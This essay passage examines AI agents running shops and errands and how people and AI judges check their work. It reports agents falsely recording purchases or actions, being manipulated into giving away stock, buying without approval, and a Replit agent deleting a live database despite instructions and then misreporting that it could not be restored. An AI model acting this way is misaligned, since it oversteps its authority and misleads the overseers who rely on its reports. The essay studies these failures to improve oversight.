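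By then his company was running such a shop, Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026 under an agent called Luna. Andon Labs built Luna on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and told it to make a profit while spending less than $100,000, according to SFist (2026). Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicts a profit within three months, which the founders call unlikely.

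The founders were right to be cautious. In August, OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's register of AI incidents, described the shop's losses as significant. But the losses are weak evidence of Luna's ability, because the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, new shops often lose money at first, and there was no similar shop nearby with a human manager for comparison. The specific mistakes are more informative, and they have several different causes.

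### Missing skill

Luna had the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work there. It also placed large orders that the shop didn't need. A human manager with a calendar and a stock list would rarely make either mistake, and avoiding them doesn't require a deep understanding of people.

Agents seem to make most of these mistakes when they handle many tasks at once. Before a conference in June, Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for the guests, and about 25 Fortune editors and reporters sent it requests. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but became overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

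False records are worse than late orders because they hide the problem from people who might have fixed it. AI Digest's agents did something similar in 2025 with their invented mailing list. Luna, which is a year newer, also made false statements about what it had done in the shop, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), another AI-generated summary.

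Even so, agents' skill has improved more clearly than anything else. One agent lost money selling from a fridge in early 2025, but by the end of that year its successors were running several vending machines at a profit. The telecoms scores rose just as fast. Better software around the model also helped, since a customer database keeps a record of orders that the model forgets. The lunch would still test agents where they are weak, because forty guests will reply on different days and some will change their minds.

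### Missing context

The agent made other mistakes because it lacked relevant information or overlooked its importance. One Anthropic employee asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Claudius and its boss were both enthusiastic about the deal until another employee told them about a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

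The models' training data probably covered both laws, but the models didn't apply them to what they were doing. An experienced shopkeeper might not have heard of the onion law, but she would know what she has to pay a guard.

An employee at a San Francisco store managed by an AI called Luna arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026). Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but did nothing about the lateness until Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people took part in the final decision.

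Luna had all the information it needed in its own files. A manager in the shop would have noticed the problem by the third or fourth morning, because she would have had to open up herself. The staff also noticed that no manager was there. One told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his boss "a damn near non-entity."

A café that Andon Labs runs in Sweden with an AI manager passed an inspection by the country's labour authorities, Lichtenberg reports. An agent that offered an illegal wage six months earlier would have been a risky choice for that job, so The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* goes too far in concluding from these experiments that the commerce improves while the judgement does not. But Andon Labs was there to help, and an inspection covers written rules, which an agent can look up. There is no written rule for when a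 manager should talk to an employee about being late.

### Manipulation by others

The customers in Anthropic's office often tried to mislead the agent, Claudius, which makes the shop a better test of negotiation than simulated customers. When Anthropic asked its employees to name the AI boss, one of them claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed him without evidence. After another suggestion, it announced that a human employee, Mihir, had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the experiment had to take back control. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal did more damage when they tested the system, manipulating it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

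Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions the way a friend who wants to be nice would. An agent that books a lunch for the son should be nice to him, but it has to be firm with the restaurant. If the manager says that families in mourning usually take the premium menu, an agent with this habit may agree to that menu without questioning it.

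Newer agents are harder to fool. At the Fortune trial, an editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and told Vendo to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected it, and also refused to buy firearms. But both requests were rather blatant, and an agent can recognise a forged letter asking for forbidden goods more easily than a plausible lie about how many people want a room.

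The decline in successful tricks at Anthropic is also hard to interpret. Claudius gave away less in the second phase partly because it had better instructions, but also because employees had grown tired of asking. A restaurant manager who negotiates for a living and will receive more and more calls from agents has good reason to keep trying.

### Legal and social standing

The last kind of failure comes mostly from limits on what AI systems are allowed to do, rather than from a lack of ability. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't rent a shop or employ anyone in its own name. Andon Labs signed the lease for Andon Market and legally employs the workers Luna selects, with guaranteed pay. Anthropic never let Claudius pay for anything directly, so that it would always have to check with a human before a purchase.

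Newer models have no more legal standing than older ones, but their owners have given them more authority to act on their behalf. Luna can do business with a company credit card because Andon Labs will pay the bill. The son could do the same by giving the agent his card and telling the restaurant that it acts for him. That wouldn't settle who is legally responsible if the agent then says something false.

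Identity checks are harder to delegate to an AI agent. If a bank sends a code to a customer's phone and the agent can read the customer's messages, the payment will go through. But the code is meant to confirm that the customer is present, so an agent that enters it defeats the purpose. Banks could let customers openly authorise agents, for instance with a spending limit. Whether this barrier remains could therefore depend on what banks allow rather than on how good the models become.

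An AI agent's social standing depends on how other people choose to treat it. The applicants who hung up on the AI interviewer had no complaint about its questions, and the borrowers who broke a promise to the AI understood what it wanted. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name, lists vendors who stopped replying among the difficulties of the job, although human shopkeepers have the same complaint. Familiarity may reduce people's reluctance to deal with an AI, and the 78% of applicants who chose the AI interviewer are some evidence of this. However, those applicants were looking for entry-level work and had little to gain from insisting on a person.

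### Agents that hire people

An agent without a body can pay people to do physical work. Luna found painters for the shop on the review site Yelp and sent them an inquiry. It also advertised jobs, held interviews and hired staff. For the café in Sweden, another agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. These cases support the argument that an agent can manage with only a keyboard and a phone.

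An AI agent that hires people also needs supervision, because hiring the wrong person is an expensive mistake. According to the OECD's summary, system errors led Andon Labs' agent, Luna, to try to hire someone in Afghanistan for a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs has promised its staff guaranteed pay, which protects them from such mistakes, but a small business that let an agent do its hiring would have to bear the cost itself.

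For the lunch, the agent could pay someone who lives near the church to visit the restaurant and photograph the entrance. This would cost far less than a planner and settle the question of the stairs better than a phone call. For this errand, the visitor would not need to know anything about the family. But he would photograph only what the agent asked about, and might not think to mention a dance floor in the room next door.

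## Checking the work

A photograph of the restaurant's entrance shows whether there are stairs, but the son needs to know whether the whole lunch is right. In a full check, the checker works out what the client wanted, inspects the result, compares it with facts outside the document, and decides whether to accept it.

For the lunch, the checker has to start from what the family wants, which is more than the son said. She then reads the booking, the menu and the message to the guests, and compares them with the undertaker's timetable, the restaurant's actual kitchen hours and the condition of the widow's knees. Finally, she decides whether the lunch is good enough or somebody should ring the restaurant again.

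A check can go wrong at any of these steps. A reviewer who only compares the booking with the original sentence will approve a lunch that starts before the burial ends. A reviewer who never looks outside the documents will trust a confirmation that the agent made up. Andon Labs' Vendo, for example, recorded purchases it had never made.

### What can settle the question

In some work all four steps are quick. Programmers, for example, write tests that run in seconds. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with a similarly simple task, in which an AI reviewer checks short briefs on three companies' revenue, net income and operating margin. The researchers planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The request is clear, and the companies' official filings contain all the outside facts the reviewer needs. It can look up single lines in the filings, and nine lookups cover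 everything.

Parts of the funeral lunch are like this, but other parts are not.

| Question about the lunch | What can settle it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking for the right day? | The confirmation and the death notice | Seconds |
| Will the kitchen still be open after the burial? | The restaurant and the undertaker | After two calls |
| Does the family want speeches? | The son and his mother | When they reply |
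| Will the two uncles keep the peace? | The lunch itself | Three weeks |

Even in programming, a test checks only what its author thought to check, so code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. When that happens, somebody has to notice the mistake.

### How many errors people catch

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people notice defects in an AI agent's code. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

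Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. When a test failed visibly, they easily found the problem. Those who dealt with a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8.

Seeing a failure helped participants catch hidden defects, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest a problem with good agents, because their reviewers see few failures that remind them to look closely.

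Skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation turns workers into supervisors, who lose the practice they need to step in when the system fails. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Their experiment showed that reviewers need skill, but it lasted a single session and so could not show whether reviewers lose that skill over time.

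Bainbridge's point applies better to a professional planner than to the son. A planner who only approves agents' bookings may forget what to ask a restaurant. The son did not learn about his mother's knees by booking restaurants, so he won't forget about them when he stops booking them himself.

### Being swayed by the answer

Reviewers also tend to see what the system's output leads them to expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very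 experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

In another experiment in the same paper, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice made the recipients less accurate whichever label it carried, so the problem may not be a special faith in machines. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

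People can also be too suspicious of an AI's work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public on a task where an AI sometimes contradicted their first answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A reviewer who does this makes good work worse, so a person and an AI together can be less accurate than the AI alone. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Human reviewers have not changed since those experiments, although the AI systems used in them are now old.

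### The ordinary standard of human checking

A catch rate of 39% is less alarming when compared with how well people check other people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI in science, describes trials in which journal reviewers read papers with planted errors. In one, 203 reviewers caught about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% missed that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors, and short training courses barely helped.

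Experts who check an AI judge do about as well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

These figures come mostly from laboratory studies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Participants checking work for an imaginary client have little reason to spend ten minutes instead of five. The son cares about the lunch and knows the guests, so he would probably do better than 39% on the stairs and worse on the cancellation terms.

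### Showing reviewers how the agent worked

Reviewers who miss errors in the finished work might catch more of them by watching the agent as it works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents this way because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch errors. Some errors, such as a careless remark to the restaurant about the family quarrel, leave no trace in the result.

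But a record of the process can mislead reviewers too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that browses the web. In the first, one task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, which only three of the six people noticed.

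In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. Those who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions recognised wrong answers 65% of the time, compared with 39% for those who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the steps looked reasonable.

The third study tested a fuller display built around the list. Participants found errors faster with it. Their overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display, but the group was too small for that difference to be meaningful. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the ordinary one (3.6).

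This matters when the agent tells the son that it assumed everybody would come straight from the church. Such a message helps if it includes the wrong assumption, but if the agent has left that one out, a tidy list of the others may only reassure him.

### AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get bored and costs little to run a thousand times. The Remote Labor Index allows a hard test of such a judge because it has human verdicts on the same work.

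The Center for AI Safety built a judge, an agent that opens the AI's and the professional's files in the proper software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human graders' rate. Then they ran it on two newer models.

| Work by | Human graders passed | AI judge passed |
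|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At these rates, the judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects and people passed 15. Even if the judge passed all 15 that people did, its other 28 approvals, about two in three, were for projects that people had rejected.

The match on the older models proved little. Nearly all of their work was bad, so any judge that rejected almost everything would have come close to 3%. The newer models presumably produced more work that looked acceptable, so a judge had to tell good work from bad.

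The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. A company can use such a judge to find out whether its new model is better than its old one, but a client can't use it to decide whether to pay for a particular ring.

In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it supposedly showed was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to catch this, and the Center for AI Safety explains that a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do so. The judge therefore has the same weakness as the worker. Similarly, an AI that reads the restaurant's confirmation but can't call the restaurant will pass an invented booking.

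This weakness is probably temporary. The results date from July 2026, and agents have since become much better at doing the projects, so a judge built on a current model should also be better at opening the files.

A simpler judge could work through a checklist instead. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for their human graders, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard, especially in design, so they asked for an overall judgement. A checklist for the lunch would have the same problem. A sports bar's function room with football scarves on the wall could be quiet, private, step-free and near the church, and still be unsuitable.

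OpenAI had more encouraging results with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to compare two pieces of work as an expert would. The model agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. That gap of five percentage points is small, but the researchers still do not consider the model a full substitute for experts.

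Experienced professionals agreed with each other in only 71% of comparisons, even with a complete brief. Competent checkers may disagree about much office work, and hiring a second expert may not settle the question. Agreement rates also don't show whether the grader's errors lean in one direction, as those of the Remote Labor Index judge did.

### AI systems that look for errors

AI reviewers do rather well at finding specific mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. An earlier tool, described in *To Err Is Human* (2025), found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in AI papers. People also examined 316 problems the tool had reported in unaltered papers and found that 83% were real.

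The worst system did about as well as the human journal reviewers, while the best one and the earlier tool did roughly twice as well. The comparison is rough because the planted errors were different and Litvak did not count false alarms. Without that count, a useless system that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

The errors AI reviewers miss matter more for human-world tasks. Seven of Litvak's errors got past every system, and all seven were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports a similar pattern in 72 student research projects, where AI agents reliably caught problems with code, data and technique but missed problems of interpretation and context. The burial is the same kind of omission, because nothing in the restaurant's confirmation is false.

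### Agents that check their own work

An agent can also review its work before handing it over. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, including by turning each page into an image and looking at it. The share of agents that looked at the images rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of the PDF files, disappeared. The share of slide presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred the model's work to the professional's more often, by five percentage points.

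This improvement is easy to make, and it suggests that the model itself could have found some of the faults that human reviewers used to find. But nearly two thirds of the presentations still had serious errors after the check.

Agents also tend to overrate their own work, so the Center for AI Safety gave each agent on the Remote Labor Index a separate critic. The Center found this setup especially useful and reports that it improves results, but doesn't say by how much.

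The critic's approval is weaker evidence of quality than it may seem. Human graders rejected about 92% of Opus 4.8's projects after the critic had reviewed them. The researchers had set the budget so that most projects would not exhaust it, so the critic must have approved many projects that people then rejected.

Self-review works best on faults that are visible in the work itself, such as a black square or a picture cut off at the edge of the page. The critic compares the work with the brief, so it can miss problems caused by something the brief leaves out. For example, if the brief doesn't mention the burial, the worker and critic will both accept a one o'clock lunch, even if the two conflict.

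### When two checkers make the same mistake

A second check helps most when it misses different errors from the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, an error has a 9% chance of getting past both. If they miss the same errors, the chance stays at 30% and the second check adds nothing. Anthropic's shop came close to the second case when it put an AI boss in charge of an agent that ran on the same model.

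AI models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. Among 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on questions with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models.

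Shared mistakes also distort how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This overrated weaker models, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the key, and underrated stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong when the key was wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of AI judges is worth, using a standard formula from survey statistics:

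effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Nine models from seven companies had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, two such judges are worth 1.4, and a panel of any size is worth less than 2.6.

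The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items. If they had erred independently, such unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong, but 9.1% of them were. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, though that rests on treating the people as interchangeable.

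The panel included GPT-4o and other models that are now old. Newer work finds a little more independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the company, the instructions or the training run did not remove the shared errors. The overlap can be even greater on professional questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right.

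Litvak's results seem to contradict this, because his systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one alone caught 71. The results differ because the answers were combined differently. In a vote, a model with the right answer loses to several that share a mistake. In Colombian law, at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but it was often outvoted. In a search for errors, only one reviewer needs to flag a mistake for somebody to look at it. Several AI reviewers are therefore worth having if each can flag mistakes on its own, provided that somebody can tell the real mistakes from the false alarms.

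A human check is worth most for the remaining errors, which no AI reviewer notices. People can catch them without being better checkers, as long as they know different things. The son may overlook a wrong date that any AI would catch, but he knows about the burial. His check loses some of this value if he sees the agent's answer first, as the radiologists did. The agent would do better to ask him when the guests will leave the cemetery before it shows him a booking for one o'clock.

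### Whether checking will be automated too

Some writers expect checking to become the main human job. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, argues that as AI makes documents easy to produce, the ability to evaluate them becomes scarce and office workers become auditors. Hua calls this the verification bottleneck. The paper comes from a small company and relies mostly on history and theory, but Brand and Burnham expect a similar shift towards planning and checking.

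One reply is that an auditor also works with a keyboard and a telephone. If agents can do all the other work done with those tools, they can audit too.

The reply is probably right about two of the four steps. AI systems already inspect documents at least as thoroughly as the volunteers in the peer review trials, and their trouble with 3D files should diminish as they become more skilled. They can also compare a document with outside facts, by looking up a filing or ringing the restaurant to ask when the kitchen closes. Someone such as an undertaker might refuse to talk to a machine, but the obstacle would then be the agent's standing rather than its ability to check.

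Shared errors are a better objection. Kim and colleagues found more overlap among the errors of more accurate models, so as models improve, their mistakes may become rarer but harder for another model to catch. That pattern comes from comparing models that existed in 2025 and may not hold for later ones. A system trained to disagree, or given records the first agent didn't have, might be an exception. Rarer mistakes also leave less for any checker to do.

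People also need to check that automated checking works. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating every judge against verified answers for each model it assesses. The Remote Labor Index shows why: a judge tuned for one generation of models was badly wrong about the next. People have to grade new samples for this calibration, but a few hundred graded projects can be enough for millions of tasks, so the work won't employ many of the people whose jobs the agents take over.

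### What only the client can say

The other two steps depend on the client. Working out what he wanted can require his testimony, meaning his own statement of what he meant, wants or will accept. An agent can interview him, and may ask better questions than a tired planner, but it can't supply the answers. No record contains what the son has never told anyone. Ahn and colleagues found that models capture little of what sets one person's views apart, so predicting his answers is a poor substitute so far.

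People also revise their testimony when they see the result, so it is not a fixed standard. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked an agent for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that it had found five of six, and called that "probably good enough." Others changed their requests after seeing the options. A judge that held the agent to the original request would have failed the tuna search, though the participant was happy with it, and might pass work that a user no longer wants. The researchers conclude that review by users will probably remain important even as models improve.

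The decision to accept is partly different, because the client can delegate it in advance. The son can tell the agent to book anything under £1,500 within ten minutes' walk, so nobody has to ask him about the deposit. He gives up the chance to say no, which he may be glad to do in the week of a funeral, but his instructions can only cover wishes he has already formed.

So only a small part of checking needs a human, and that part needs a particular person. A hired reviewer, like an AI judge, would have to ask the son what he meant, and the agent can do that itself. The son can speak only for his own wishes and what he happens to know. He may be wrong about whether his mother wants a restaurant, in which case the agent should have asked her. He can say that the uncles haven't spoken for ten years, but not how they will behave when they are seated near each other.

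## What goes wrong when nobody checks

Suppose the son is too tired to read the agent's message and forwards it to the forty guests. This is unverified delegation, and the family has to deal with any mistake the agent made. The agent may have pursued the wrong goal, guessed wrongly at something the request left out, invented a fact, exceeded its authority, or corrupted something it only had to copy, such as the guest list. The son would miss each kind of error for a different reason, and each has already happened to someone who left work to an AI system.

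### Wrong goals

Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that Annica Benning returned a swimsuit and asked her AI agent, made by the start-up Instinct, to show her some alternatives. The agent bought a bikini instead. It had sent her a link to approve its choice, but she says she never did. The order went through because the agent used store credit, and only credit card payments needed her approval.

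Benning expected a list of swimsuits, so she had no reason to watch for a purchase. She learned of it from a confirmation email, and by then she couldn't cancel. The same could happen to the son if he asked what a lunch for forty would cost and the agent booked one.

### Gaps filled wrongly

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a start-up, had one agent for his private finances and another for his company's Slack messages. The finance agent posted his bank balances and the costs of his house project to a company channel. Mac said the agent had confused chat groups with similar names and "handled an ambiguous instruction badly." He had been using it since August without trouble, and he learned of the mistake only because an employee warned him.

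Mac knew which group he meant, so his instruction didn't look ambiguous to him. People who don't realise they left something out won't check how the agent filled it in, so wrong guesses are hard to catch.

Sometimes the agent has the information it needs but doesn't use it. Benning's agent booked her a dinner in New York on an evening when she had other plans, though she says it had that information. It then cancelled the booking and persuaded the restaurant to waive a $50-a-head fee, so agents can fix some of their own mistakes once somebody points them out.

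These accounts come from the users, and Mint published no records from the agents. Courts and companies have documented the other kinds of error much better.

### Invented facts

In the best-known case, from 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such errors. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned whether the decisions were real, the two lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up.

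An invented decision looks like a real one, with named parties, a court and quotations, so a reader has to look it up to discover that it is fake. These lawyers had turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, which also made it hard for them to check the results.

Damien Charlotin, who runs a database of legal cases in which someone relied on material invented by AI, had identified 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases, 53% were invented decisions, 26% were wrong descriptions of real decisions and 20% were false quotations (Legal Reader, *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*).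 A wrong description is harder to catch than an invented case because a quick search will confirm that the decision exists.

The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools. The latest figures may still rise as more decisions are found, and a shift towards less obvious mistakes would not show up in the database. Hicks warns of arguments that subtly hurt the client, which can't be found by looking up citations.

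Courts have made the same mistake. In October 2026 a federal appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case about teaching diversity in schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) explains that a law clerk had used an AI tool in preparing a temporary order blocking a state law. The order cited a nonexistent decision, misidentified the parties, quoted passages that are not in the law and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge said the draft should never have been filed and called the errors clerical. Court orders normally pass from a clerk to a judge, so in principle this one already had a second reader.

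A person checking an everyday order can also miss an item that an AI agent added by mistake. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, recounts that an investor, Matt Smith, received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart and could not explain why. But according to the agent's message, Smith had checked out the cart himself. He didn't notice the eggs, presumably because he was expecting the items on his list.

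False information can also harm people who never chose to delegate anything. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and then could not get the difference back. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

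Air Canada had delegated customer questions to the chatbot and had no reason to notice the error until a customer complained. But the case is weak evidence about today's AI. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT was released, and the airline never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have repeated a badly written script.

### Exceeded authority

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code, but Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that it deleted his live database. According to SFist (2025), it also produced false reports and fake user data, and claimed that the deleted data could not be recovered.

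That claim was wrong too. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes how to restore a project, including its database, to an earlier state. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent anyway. The company recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog.

Lemkin discovered the deletion when he came back to the project. A person who has told an agent to do nothing has little reason to watch it, so an agent that ignores the instruction can do more damage before anyone looks. The agent's false statement about recovery could then have led Lemkin to rebuild by hand what Replit could restore.

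Software limits are more reliable than instructions here. If the son doesn't want the agent to pay a deposit yet, he can withhold his card instead of asking it to wait.

### Silent damage

The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed an IT system that the Australian government uses to penalise jobseekers who break the rules. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) puts the contract at A$439,000. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its staff had also used AI for two small jobs just before submitting the work. They had it shorten a summary of a court case that they had already prepared, and they gave it their full list of sources so it could complete and format the citations.

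The final report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. A journalist described these errors in a message included in letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which had commissioned the review. Paoli (2025) reports that the report also contained a fabricated quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

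A model that formats a list of sources rewrites every entry, so it can change any of them. People check the part they asked the model to change, such as the punctuation, and assume the rest has stayed the same. The word "complete" in the instruction may also have led the model to supply details missing from the draft.

Deloitte wrote in September 2025 that its reviewers had corrected some errors in the output and missed others. In its October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" but maintained that the errors did not affect the findings. A corrected version appeared that autumn, but the department had to replace it with another in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

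A similar error could happen with the lunch if the agent sorted the guest list by table and accidentally moved "no nuts" from one cousin to another. The mistake would be easy to miss because the list would still have forty names and would look tidier than before.

### Who noticed and who paid

| Case | Who noticed | When | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimsuit | The buyer | When the confirmation arrived | The buyer, unless the shop accepts a return |
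| Eggs | The buyer | On delivery | The buyer |
| Bank balances | An employee | After the agent had posted them | The owner of the accounts |
| Avianca brief | The airline's lawyers and the judge | After filing | The lawyers and their firm, $5,000 |
| Air Canada | The customer | Within three months of booking | Air Canada, C$812.02 |
| Replit | The user | On returning to the project | The user, mainly in lost time |
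| Deloitte | An outside academic | Seven weeks after the report's date | Deloitte, A$97,587.11 |

In all these cases, people noticed the problem only after the agent's work had taken effect or reached others. In the more serious cases, an outsider with a reason to look closely often found it. The airline's lawyers wanted to win, and the academic who read Deloitte's report knew the literature on welfare law. Guests at a funeral lunch, by contrast, have no reason to check the agent's message against the undertaker's timetable.

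Organisations that passed bad output to others usually had to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It also found that Moffatt, the customer, had reasonably relied on the chatbot, because customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another.

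The judge in the Avianca case punished the lawyers for failing to act as gatekeepers, and even more for standing by the invented decisions after others had questioned them. Penalties since have mostly been modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in October. Only 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Some of these sums cover the other side's legal fees.

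Deloitte repaid the last instalment, about 22% of the contract. The department had demanded the money because the report fell short of professional standards and Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

Unchecked errors can also harm people who did nothing wrong. When the appeals court took the Mississippi case from the judge, it also cancelled the order blocking the state law, so the people who had sued over the law lost their protection. However, the court objected to the judge's legal reasoning as well as to the invented material.

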